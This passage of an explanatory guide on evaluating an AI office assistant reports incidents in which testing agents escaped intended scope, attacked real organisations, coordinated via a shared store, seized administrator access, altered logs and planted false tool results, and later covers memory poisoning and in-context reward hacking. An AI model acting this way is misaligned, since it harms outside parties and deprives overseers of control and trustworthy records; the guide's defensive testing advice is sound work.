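OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In May, agents began leaving each other notes in the store. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the surrounding network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the store down, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. On 20 July,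 four days after Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI connected the agents with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The rebuild fixed the flaws that responders had found, but many agents still shared one service with an outside connection, which was what had made those flaws dangerous. OpenAI has since required virtual machines for high-risk runs and put two independent sets of network controls around them, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding computer cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the runs can reach.

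### Anthropic: a connection that nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, the model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

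All three incidents happened in security exercises that involved Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The agents did not have to bypass any barrier to get online, and neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic's review.

One exercise had another design fault, since its invented target company shared a name with a real website. In four runs the agent had trouble reaching the invented target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. The agent gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

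The first search was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is not a failure rate, because Anthropic deliberately included training runs and many tests unrelated to security.

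In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it checked its recent internal evaluations, it found no escapes from its own sandboxes, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had compromised outside systems.

### UK AI Security Institute: an open connection by design

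The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges on two simulated networks. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not independent events.

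In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute has found no real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

The virtual machines worked throughout, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack the institute's own systems. The institute had granted internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. It had not told the agents to stay off outside systems, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope.

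The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation itself, which could have raised the alarm sooner. Access to the open internet also linked runs that should have been separate. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

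Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced similar cases on the same day as the institute.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None directly; packages through an internal store | None | Open |
| Main cause | Flaws in a service that many runs shared | A partner's environment had an open connection | Open access without tight limits or live monitoring |
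| Extent | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | Seven runs in four incidents | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| How it came to light | An alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure | A search of old transcripts | General security monitoring |
| Result of a simple connection test beforehand | "Closed", despite the route through the store | "Open", which would have exposed the mistake | "Open", as intended |

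### Checks before and during a run

The last row shows why the practice needs several checks. A connection test would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would have falsely reassured OpenAI, and the institute would have learned nothing new from it.

Isolation starts with denying every connection, then adding the few that the test requires. If the practice instead listed the addresses to block, it would never find out about one it forgot, whereas forgetting a permitted address stops the test from working, so somebody notices. Anthropic now asks its partners to permit only the outside connection to the model provider by default, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the environment. An Inspect-style harness makes even that connection unnecessary.

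Each permitted service needs checking as carefully as the boundary itself, to see whether it can reach anything the agent can't. In the copied office, the main concern is the mail server, because it normally forwards messages to other servers. The practice should disable forwarding and place the server inside the closed network. The practice can also give the fictitious patients email addresses at a domain it owns, so that any message that did escape would come back to the practice.

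Then somebody has to test the forbidden connections before every run. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the environment was closed, so a plan or a diagram is poor evidence. A script can do the test:

1. From the machine where the assistant's tools run, try to reach a public website, the office's real mail server, the harness and another run's sandbox. Every attempt must fail.
2. Repeat this from every other machine in the sandbox, including the mail server. Anthropic locates the open connection on machines that Claude accessed during the exercise, so a test from the agent's starting point alone might have missed it.
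3. Send a message from the copied mail server to an outside mailbox that the practice controls, and confirm that it does not arrive.
4. Try a connection that should work, such as a calendar search. If this fails too, the test script may be broken, and the earlier failures prove nothing.
5. Store the results with the run, and start it only if all of them are right.

This procedure finds wrong settings but not unknown flaws in permitted services, which were OpenAI's problem. To look for those flaws, Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. They do this under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and they instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The practice can reasonably skip this exercise for an assistant without a command line, because a wrong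 setting is a much more likely source of trouble in a small office.

Runs must also share nothing that they can write to. If twenty copies of the assistant use one mail server, a confirmation from one run will appear in another run's inbox, and the results are worthless even if no agent misbehaves. Each run needs its own mail server, calendar and credentials. If runs need software packages, the tester can give each one a read-only copy. To check the separation, the tester leaves a marker in one run, such as an odd calendar entry, then looks for it from a second run active at the same time and from a third started after the reset. The third run is needed because leftover data can connect runs that never overlap. On 19 July, agents in a new evaluation at OpenAI found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

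Logs should be kept where the agent can't change them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the joint investigation, reports that ExploitGym agents altered some activity logs within their reach, but that he and his colleagues saw no successful change to the records behind the transcripts they read. Keeping those records outside the sandbox evidently helped. But over 7% of the transcripts contained false tool results that agents had planted, all of them small and easy to notice. The agents could do this without editing the log, because they falsified the results inside the sandbox and the software outside recorded them as they arrived.

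A protected log can therefore still contain false entries, which is another reason to compare the harness's log with the mail server's. A separate computer can copy the mail server's log every few seconds by reading it from the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no connection to that computer. The network equipment can record every attempted connection. If the three records disagree, the run doesn't count until someone has explained why.

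Finally, the practice should save the configuration of each run. According to The Decoder, METR recommends that investigators of such incidents first establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. Anthropic had to infer from old transcripts which runs had been online, and its first attempt missed some. It could have looked most of this up if it had stored a connection test for every run. The evidence record should include the software versions, the accounts in use and the network rules. The practice should record the rules from the running system, because Anthropic's intended rules were fine and a record of them would not have shown the problem.

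Checks made before a run can't catch changes that happen during it. The institute and Anthropic are adding monitors that watch a test live and can block an action or end the run. A simple monitor can stop the run at the first attempt to reach a forbidden address. Anthropic also recommends stating the limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. An instruction can't replace a closed network, but it is easy to add and removes one source of confusion.

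### Whether closed environments understate capability

A serious argument for leaving the internet open is that an attacker can look up documentation and download tools. An agent that fails on a closed network may have lacked only a program it could have quickly found online. Underestimating a model is a bad error for an institute that tries to detect dangerous abilities before the model's release. Anthropic also calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

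But a tester can copy much of what the internet would supply into the sandbox. Tools and documentation can come from a read-only collection. Replicas can stand in for websites, code-hosting services and mail providers, and record every request. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says both of the institute's challenges could be solved without the open internet. That is the vendor's interpretation, but it fits the institute's own finding that some agents went out of scope even in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

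A decoy is a false credential or server that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it means the agent has left its scope. OpenAI is adding such decoys to its research systems. They can also reveal more than a blocked connection, which shows only that the agent made a request. If a decoy accepts the request, the tester can see what the agent would have done next, without harm to anyone outside the sandbox.

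Some evidence suggests that replicas bring out the relevant behaviour. Anthropic built closed simulations of the incidents, and in one of them Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic knew by then what to imitate, which weakens this evidence. Its tests before release had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope, and they gave no warning of behaviour this severe. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is in a replica, which affects how well any sandbox result predicts behaviour elsewhere.

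A replica contains only what its builder thought to include, so an agent's failure on a closed network shows only that it did not succeed with the tools and services provided. A closed network is still a better default than open access, because a tester who suspects that a missing tool held the agent back can add it and run the test again, but she can't undo an attack on a stranger's server.

Some questions will still require a live connection. The institute now requires a positive justification for each connection, and Anthropic works with evaluators of its unreleased models to check whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The safest live connection reaches only a short list of destinations, through a gateway that blocks any request to change data. Testers also have to check the gateway, because in May agents at OpenAI used a service for controlled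 web access to create a repository on Hugging Face.

The argument for openness is weak for the medical practice, because its assistant needs few outside systems. The assistant does not browse the web, and a mock can replace a laboratory's results service or a text-message provider. A closed network mainly removes the behaviour of other people's mail systems, which reject messages, delay them and send automatic replies. The practice can imitate this by having some of the invented mailboxes return delivery failures and out-of-office notices, and then check whether the assistant mistakes an automatic reply for a patient's answer.

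## Adding persistent memory and measuring what it changes

So far, every run in the closed copy of the office has begun with an empty memory. In the real office, the assistant would accumulate notes: one patient can only come before nine, another wants her letters in large print, and the receptionist likes short drafts. These notes can change the assistant's behaviour as much as a new system prompt. If the practice tests 300 confirmations with an empty memory, it learns how the assistant behaves on its first day. After six months of notes, the practice would be running a different system, so it needs to find out what the notes improve and which errors they add.

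### How an agent stores and retrieves memories

A memory system writes new entries, retains them, retrieves some for the model and deletes others. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats updating, which replaces the content of an existing entry, as a separate operation. Older systems use fixed rules to determine when each operation happens, while many newer ones leave this to the model, usually through tool calls.

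| Design | What the system stores | What the model receives | A likely error at the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, word for word | All of it, as long as it fits | A patient's old and new addresses both appear |
| Recent window | The last few messages | All of them | The assistant forgets a request from last week |
| Semantic retrieval | Every message, indexed by meaning | The entries closest in meaning to the new message | A similar case from another patient appears |
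| Summaries | Condensed entries, sometimes in place of the originals | Summaries, or a mixture | An exception disappears, or two facts merge |
| Files the agent edits | Notes in ordinary text files | Whatever the agent or the harness opens | The assistant follows an outdated note of its own |

Semantic retrieval relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone e-mails to ask if they can "come in a bit later", the agent can then find an earlier note about rescheduling, even if the e-mail and the note share no words.

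Many systems combine several designs. In an early example, Generative Agents (Park and colleagues, 2023), simulated characters stored observations along with "reflections", general conclusions that the model drew from them. According to *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the system scores memories for retrieval by their recency, importance and similarity to the current situation. A language model rates a memory's importance when the system stores it. This way, a note from March about a severe allergy can outrank yesterday's question about parking. Lam and colleagues point out that developers had to tune such rules by hand, and that the system could not learn from its mistakes in managing memory.

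Deletion can also follow a formula. Lam and colleagues give one from earlier work in which the relevance of a memory falls with time:

w = exp(−(t/η)<sup>κ</sup>)

Here t is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how quickly memories fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days, a memory last retrieved 60 days ago has a relevance of about 0.14 if κ is 1 and about 0.02 if κ is 2. The system archives or deletes any memory that falls below a chosen threshold. But every retrieval resets t to zero, so a wrong address that the assistant uses each week will never fade. The practice needs a way to correct such an entry directly.

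### What memory can improve

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household where the agent finds, cleans and puts away objects. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of the tasks without memory and 90% with the full logs of earlier tasks in its context. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 79% and 92%, respectively.

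The same approach helped much less in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 52% to 59%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 68% to 66%. One likely reason is that ALFWorld has only six types of task, so an old log often contains almost the whole solution to a new one.

The practice's e-mails also fall into a few types, and a record of how the receptionist books a double appointment could help the assistant with the next one. But most of what the assistant would remember concerns individual patients. A fact about one patient rarely helps with another, and may do harm.

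The practice should therefore test the assistant on the practice's own tasks with and without memory to measure the benefit. Memory may add little to confirmations, because the date and time are in the calendar and the address is in the patient's record. If the assistant confirms appointments equally well without memory, the practice can switch memory off for messages the assistant sends alone and keep it for drafting, where the receptionist still checks the result.

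### How repeated summarising changes a memory

A full history eventually outgrows the context window, so many systems have a language model summarize it repeatedly. This can cause semantic drift, in which the meaning of an entry gradually changes as the system rewrites it. Suppose a patient writes that she might move to the Friday clinic if her daughter can drive. The first summary records that she plans to move to Fridays. The next records that she attends on Fridays, and the assistant offers her a Friday appointment that she can't get to.

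In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how often memories got an event's timing wrong or misstated whether it was planned, uncertain or real. When Google's Gemma model wrote the memories, 8.4% had the wrong timing after the first extraction and 69.7% did by the fourth round of rewriting. Errors about whether something had happened rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Alibaba's Qwen model, both rates ended above 90%. Other things also varied between rounds, including the set of records, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting.

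Summaries lose facts as well as distort them. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), a conversation went through three rounds of compaction, each of which also added a new conversation to the summary. Only 36.8% of the original facts survived. The survival rate was highest for general knowledge, at 62.0%, compared with 31.5% for facts about particular events and 36.3% for corrections to the agent's way of working. An office assistant depends heavily on the last two kinds. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that merging memories tends to remove unusual events and exceptions, such as the one patient the practice must never phone at home.

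A more controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates the effect of rewriting a memory from the effect of the quality of its source material. They chose 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, and had it build a memory from the correct solutions. When the model summarised all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to just over half by the tenth round. Since all the solutions were correct, the updates caused the drop.

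Zhang and colleagues then restricted how the model could update its memory, using a longer series of puzzles. With the usual method, in which the model rewrites old entries, accuracy was 43.2%. It was 50.0% when the model could only add entries, 64.0% when it could add and delete them, and 70.0% when it could only add entries and couldn't see the existing ones as it wrote. Keeping the raw logs without summaries gave 76.6%. They conclude that rewriting old entries was the most damaging step. Earlier mistakes that influenced later entries and details lost in the first summary also reduced accuracy.

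Stronger models do not avoid the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memory over 400 steps, free to revise and delete it. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above where it started. A tester who stopped at the peak would have concluded that memory helped both models.

By contrast, *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) tested a memory system over 20 rounds of consolidation, about ten times as many as the system uses in practice. The share of synthesised entries with invented content did not grow from its initial 27%. Retention of rare facts and answer quality both fell by 12% to 13%, much less than in the collapses above. The system's developers credit a design in which fading is reversible and memories that prove useful gain weight.

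*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these findings. When a system discards the originals, losses build up with each round because it can no longer go back to them for a detail it needs. The paper also notes that common memory benchmarks do not measure this accumulation.

The remedy is for the practice to keep every original message, which takes up little disk space, and always build new summaries from the originals. An automatic check on new entries offers limited protection. Of the 391 memory entries that Liu and Zhao could classify, 78 lacked adequate support in the earlier conversation. Three models checked the entries in three different ways, and every combination of model and method let through at least 59% of the unsupported ones.

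### Why errors over time are a poor measure

The obvious way to measure the effect of memory is to let the assistant work through several months of e-mail and count its errors. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this with the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company, which held 1,867 e-mails from January 2000 to August 2001. The total number of violations, such as leaked private information or unauthorised promises, rose over time both for the agent with memory and for one without it.

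As Enron approached collapse, the volume of e-mail grew and the subjects became more sensitive, so later messages offered more chances to go wrong. The agent with memory committed more violations than the one without, but the upward curve could not show how much of the increase came from memory. A medical practice would face the same difficulty in winter, when more patients write and more of them are ill.

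The paper aims to isolate temporal memory contamination, its term for harmless material from earlier tasks causing an unsafe response to a later, unrelated one. This can happen without any single memory operation failing. In one example, an assistant in a medical practice has stored notes on a diabetic patient's treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant uses the first patient's details in its reply.

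### Frozen snapshots, fixed probes and a no-memory baseline

Their method keeps the test messages the same and changes only the memory. A memory snapshot is a frozen copy of the agent's memory at a known point, and a probe is a fixed test input that the tester gives to the agent at several such points. The practice could apply the method like this:

1. Choose 40 probe e-mails and leave them unchanged for the whole study.
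2. Start with an empty memory and let the assistant process 200 ordinary e-mails from fictitious patients. Save a snapshot, and repeat this after every further 200.
3. Give the assistant each probe with a fresh copy of the snapshot, and discard the copy afterwards, so that no probe can affect the next.
4. Give it the same probe with the same model and settings but nothing from memory. This is the no-memory baseline.
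5. Compare the two responses, and trace any new error to a specific entry in the retrieved memory.

A probe counts as a memory-induced violation if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the harness retrieved. For a memory design a after ℓ interactions, and a set T of probes, the memory-induced violation rate is

q<sub>a</sub>(ℓ) = (1/|T|) × Σ<sub>x∈T</sub> U<sub>a</sub>(x, ℓ)

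where |T| is the number of probes, and U<sub>a</sub>(x, ℓ) is 1 if probe x meets all three conditions and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that after 1,000 e-mails, 8 of the practice's 40 probes fail with memory. Two of the eight also fail without it, so the tester can't attribute them to memory. She traces the other six to entries about the wrong patient or to outdated facts. The rate of failures attributed to memory is 6/40, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. The denominator includes the two probes that failed both ways.

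With so few probes, the tester can detect only large changes. But every snapshot uses the same probes, so the tester can count how many switched from passing to failing and how many switched the other way. If memory made no difference between two snapshots, six switches would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Four would do so 12.5% of the time, so four switches in the same direction are weak evidence that memory had an effect.

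Results can also vary by chance because the model can answer the same e-mail differently on two occasions. A probe might therefore fail with memory and pass without it even if memory made no difference. The practice can run each probe five times with memory and five times without, and compare two sets of no-memory runs with each other to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

The formula counts only harm. If five other probes fail without memory and pass with it, perhaps because the patient asked for "my usual time", memory has fixed five cases and broken six. The practice should report both numbers. The practice may still decide against memory if the six failures include a breach of confidentiality and the five fixes are minor conveniences.

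An agent's memory reflects the order of its experiences as well as their content, and snapshots alone can't separate the two effects. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore rebuilt the memories after shuffling the earlier messages, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. The upward trend largely remained, so for most systems the accumulated content mattered more than its order. Order still matters for some systems, since one design, which arranges memories in a tree, had a much lower rate after the full shuffle.

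### Which designs showed the largest increase

The study compared eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university registrar's office. On the artificial streams, designs that searched widely through old material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. The rate for a recent window mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 and did not rise noticeably. Rates were lower on Enron, at roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in a similar order.

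The recent window is safer because it drops older messages. At 120 e-mails in an eight-hour day, a window of 20 messages covers 80 minutes. The assistant therefore can't confuse today's patient with someone who wrote in March, but it also can't recall what today's patient wrote last week.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also link higher rates to summaries, which can create a claim that no original message contained. In one of their examples, two employees had been promised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. The memory system condensed this into a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised her £20,000. The example is convincing, but the comparison between designs is only weak evidence for the general link. Rates also rose steeply with plain semantic retrieval, which returns no summaries, and with Generative Agents, where summaries made up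 only about 15% of what was retrieved.

The absolute rates of memory-induced violations are probably too high. A language model judged whether each response was safe, and a person checked 855 pairs of responses. The automatic procedure labelled 161 of the pairs as memory-induced violations, and the person agreed with 81 of those labels. The person found no violations that the procedure had missed. On the medical stream, about 62% of the violation labels were correct, so a reported rate of 0.4 might correspond to a true rate of about 0.25.

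The authors argue that these mistakes raise the rate equally at every snapshot and so cannot produce a false upward trend, but their figures leave some doubt. The judge wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe responses written with memory, but only 35 of 772 written without it. If retrieved text confuses the judge, more of it might cause more mistakes. The practice can guard against this by having the receptionist grade a sample from each snapshot without knowing which snapshot it came from.

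The choice of probes also affects the measured error rate. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a random set of ordinary messages and a hard set drawn from messages that had caused a violation with at least one design in a trial run. The hard set makes differences between designs easier to see, but its error rate doesn't show how often errors occur in normal use. The random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. If the practice picks its 40 probes from messages known to cause errors, a rate of 15% does not mean that 18 of the next day's 120 e-mails will go wrong. To estimate that number, it needs probes drawn at random from ordinary mail.

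Much of the danger comes from retrieving one patient's notes when answering another, so the practice can keep each patient's notes in a separate file and have the harness open only the sender's. Separate files don't help if the harness identifies the wrong patient, so the probes should include the two women with the same surname and the couple who share an e-mail address. The same study tests a monitor that examines retrieved memories before the model answers. This monitor is a guardrail and needs to be tested like any other guardrail.

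### Agents that keep their memory in files

Some agents have no retrieval system and keep their notes in text files that they read and edit. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested two such platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, which give an agent access to a user's files and command line. In each of 20 probes, the agent's memory contained a note it had written about a routine task, such as checking that a service was running. Following the note carelessly would expose a password. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of unrelated, harmless developer conversations to the memory.

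The violation rate rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 (two of 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (six of 20) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

The paper suggests two causes. A longer memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, and frequent talk of settings and services may make passwords seem routine. The added text was both long and full of such talk, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Length alone doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because when Zhang and colleagues lengthened their prompts to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. However, they measured puzzle-solving, which longer prompts may not affect in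 the same way as caution.

The researchers could detect leaks without a judge because they gave every password a unique value, then searched for it in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and its tool calls. The practice can do something similar by giving each fictitious patient an invented reference number that appears nowhere else. A simple text search will then find any patient's number that turns up in a message to another patient. The search will miss leaks that don't include the number, such as a mention of somebody's diagnosis, so the receptionist still has to read a sample of the messages.

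### Preferences that change tool settings

Memory can also affect an agent's actions while its messages look normal. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study how personal preferences influence the settings of unrelated tool calls. In one scenario, the agent has a stored memory that the user skims novels. When he asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data where a "comprehensive" one is appropriate.

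The benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five personal traits and seven professional fields. The traits include impatience, thrift and a relaxed attitude to risk. Each scenario runs with no memory, with neutral personal memories, and with memories that express the trait. The researchers count how many of the important settings are worse than those chosen without memory. Across eight models, between 38% and 83% of the settings were worse with the trait memories, compared with between 5% and 12% with the neutral ones.

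Comparing the neutral memories with the no-memory baseline shows that the extra text alone caused only a few of the changes. The practice could add a similar condition to its own test by filling the memory with harmless notes unrelated to anyone's appointments.

Dabas and colleagues designed these scenarios to produce drift. A language model revised each one over four attempts to make the drift in GPT-5.2 as large as possible, so the rates measure how susceptible models are, not how often drift happens in real offices. To check that the result didn't depend on shared wording, the researchers gave each scenario the memories from a different one with the same trait. The effect was 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. They also tested public tools, and produced drift in 42 of 50 that a scanner had flagged as susceptible and 3 of 50 that it had not flagged.

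The effect also appeared with three common memory systems. These often dropped the context of a preference, so a remark about novels could reach the model as a general instruction to be quick. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory in the benchmark, but on 50 cases where relevance was less obvious, it kept only 61% of the useful memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

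If the practice's send tool has a setting for how thoroughly to check an address, a doctor's remark that he hates waiting might lead the assistant to choose the faster check. The message would read correctly, and only the log of the tool call would show the difference. The harness can fix this setting for confirmations. Where the model chooses the setting, the probes should compare the arguments of its tool calls as well as its words.

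### Memories that somebody planted

All of these errors arose without an attacker. But anyone can write to the practice's inbox, and the assistant makes notes from what it reads there, so a stranger can indirectly put text into its memory. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) review earlier work in which malicious content from ordinary interactions influenced later sessions. They warn that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that the agent later treats something a stranger once wrote as established knowledge. Their essay reports no new measurements, but the mechanism they describe is the same as in the accidental cases.

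The practice can test for this problem harmlessly by having a fictitious patient write that the office now ends every letter with a certain odd phrase. If the phrase later appears in a message to someone else, the assistant has turned a patient's claim into an office rule. Each memory entry should therefore be labelled with its source, and the harness should accept office rules only from staff. Memories that the assistant forms from approvals and ratings need separate attention, because the assistant's own behaviour influences what it stores from them.

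### What to log and how to reset

To trace an error to a memory, the tester needs to know what the assistant stored, why, and when the harness retrieved it. Source links alone are not enough. Liu and Zhao found that the sources attached to a memory were insufficient for 42.5% of entries in one dataset and 51.0% in another, but searching the earlier conversation turned up adequate support for about 60% of those insufficiently sourced entries. A tester who relied on the links would have rejected many correct entries.

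| Event | What to save |
|---|---|
| Write | The new text, the time, the source messages and the full history up to that point |
| Update or delete | The old text, the new text if there is any, and what caused the change |
| Retrieval | The entries that reached the model, their order and their scores |
| Snapshot | The number of messages processed, and the versions of the models that wrote and indexed the memory |
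| Probe | The snapshot, the response, the arguments of each tool call and the matching no-memory run |

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built each snapshot by clearing the memory and replaying the messages from the beginning. The practice can instead save copies of the memory as it goes, which is quicker. Ten snapshots at intervals of 200 messages require processing 2,000 messages in one pass, but 11,000 if every snapshot starts from an empty memory. Saved copies are also more exact, since a language model may write different notes when it rereads the same e-mails. Replay is still worth doing once or twice to see whether a result depends on one particular set of notes.

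A snapshot has to include everything that affects retrieval: the entries, the summaries, the embedding index, any files the agent edits, and the time the system last used each entry. Some systems update that time whenever they read an entry, so a probe can alter the memory without writing anything. Each probe therefore needs its own copy of the snapshot.

The reset itself goes as follows:

1. Stop the assistant and any background process that might still be writing summaries.
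2. Restore the chosen snapshot, or an empty memory for the baseline.
3. Reset the rest of the sandbox as before any other run, with the same calendar, records and clock for both runs of a probe.
4. Compare the restored memory with the saved copy before sending the first probe.

To check whether anything is left over after a reset, the tester can tell the assistant an invented fact, restore a snapshot from before she told it, and ask about the fact.

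Deletion needs a similar check. If a patient asks the practice to delete her daughter's address, removing the original note may leave the address in a summary or file. The tester deletes the note, searches every part of the memory for the address, and then sends a probe designed to elicit it. If the address turns up in either test, the system has to rebuild its summaries without the deleted note.

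## Running feedback loops and watching for drift

The memory tests used notes that the assistant took from patients' e-mails. In the real office, it would also learn from how people respond to its work, such as how quickly the receptionist approves a draft. This feedback can improve its work but can also cause drift, a change in behaviour that nobody decided on.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

Feedback can reach an agent through tool results, stored ratings, training, the reactions of users or markets, and messages from other agents.

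Tool results affect only the current run unless the assistant stores what it learned. If the calendar returns an error, for example, the assistant can correct the date and try again. The benefit can be large, but the fifteenfold gain in the Mario experiment came from feedback and rollback together, so it doesn't show how much feedback contributes alone.

An agent can carry lessons from one task to the next by saving feedback to memory. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task by reading the task's log, without access to the correct answer. The agent then wrote short lessons from its successes and failures and retrieved the relevant ones for later tasks. On WebArena's web tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with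 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Training updates change the model itself, so clearing the memory does not remove their effect. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In tests comparing versions on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. The practice doesn't train models, but its provider does, so the practice should keep the same model version throughout a test.

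Feedback from users and markets shows an agent what people like, which may differ from what is good for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience simulated by another language model. They then retrained the models on the versions the audience preferred. After one form of this training, Llama 3.1 8B's sales pitches won 55.9% of comparisons with the untrained model's, and human readers preferred them in 520 of 925. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%.

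The side effects were larger on social media. Qwen3 8B's posts won 57.5% of comparisons after the same training, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so disinformation doesn't always rise with popularity. Still, harmful content increased in 18 of the study's 20 cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Agents can divide up work by sending each other messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinating agent scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Confirming an appointment is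 also sequential, because the assistant has to check the calendar before it writes, so the practice has little reason to add a second agent.

### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising a measured score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. Researchers first studied it in training, where rewards change the model. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also happen without training, because an agent sees the results of its earlier actions in its context and adjusts to them.

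They identified two mechanisms. In output refinement, the agent repeatedly revises the same kind of work to get a better response. In their example, an agent rewrote its social media posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became more toxic as well as more engaging. In policy refinement, the agent changes its general approach. They studied this with simulated tools that returned errors, which led agents to look for workarounds the user had not authorised. At the practice, the mail server might reject a patient's address, and the assistant might then use her husband's address instead, which would clear the error but send the message to the wrong person.

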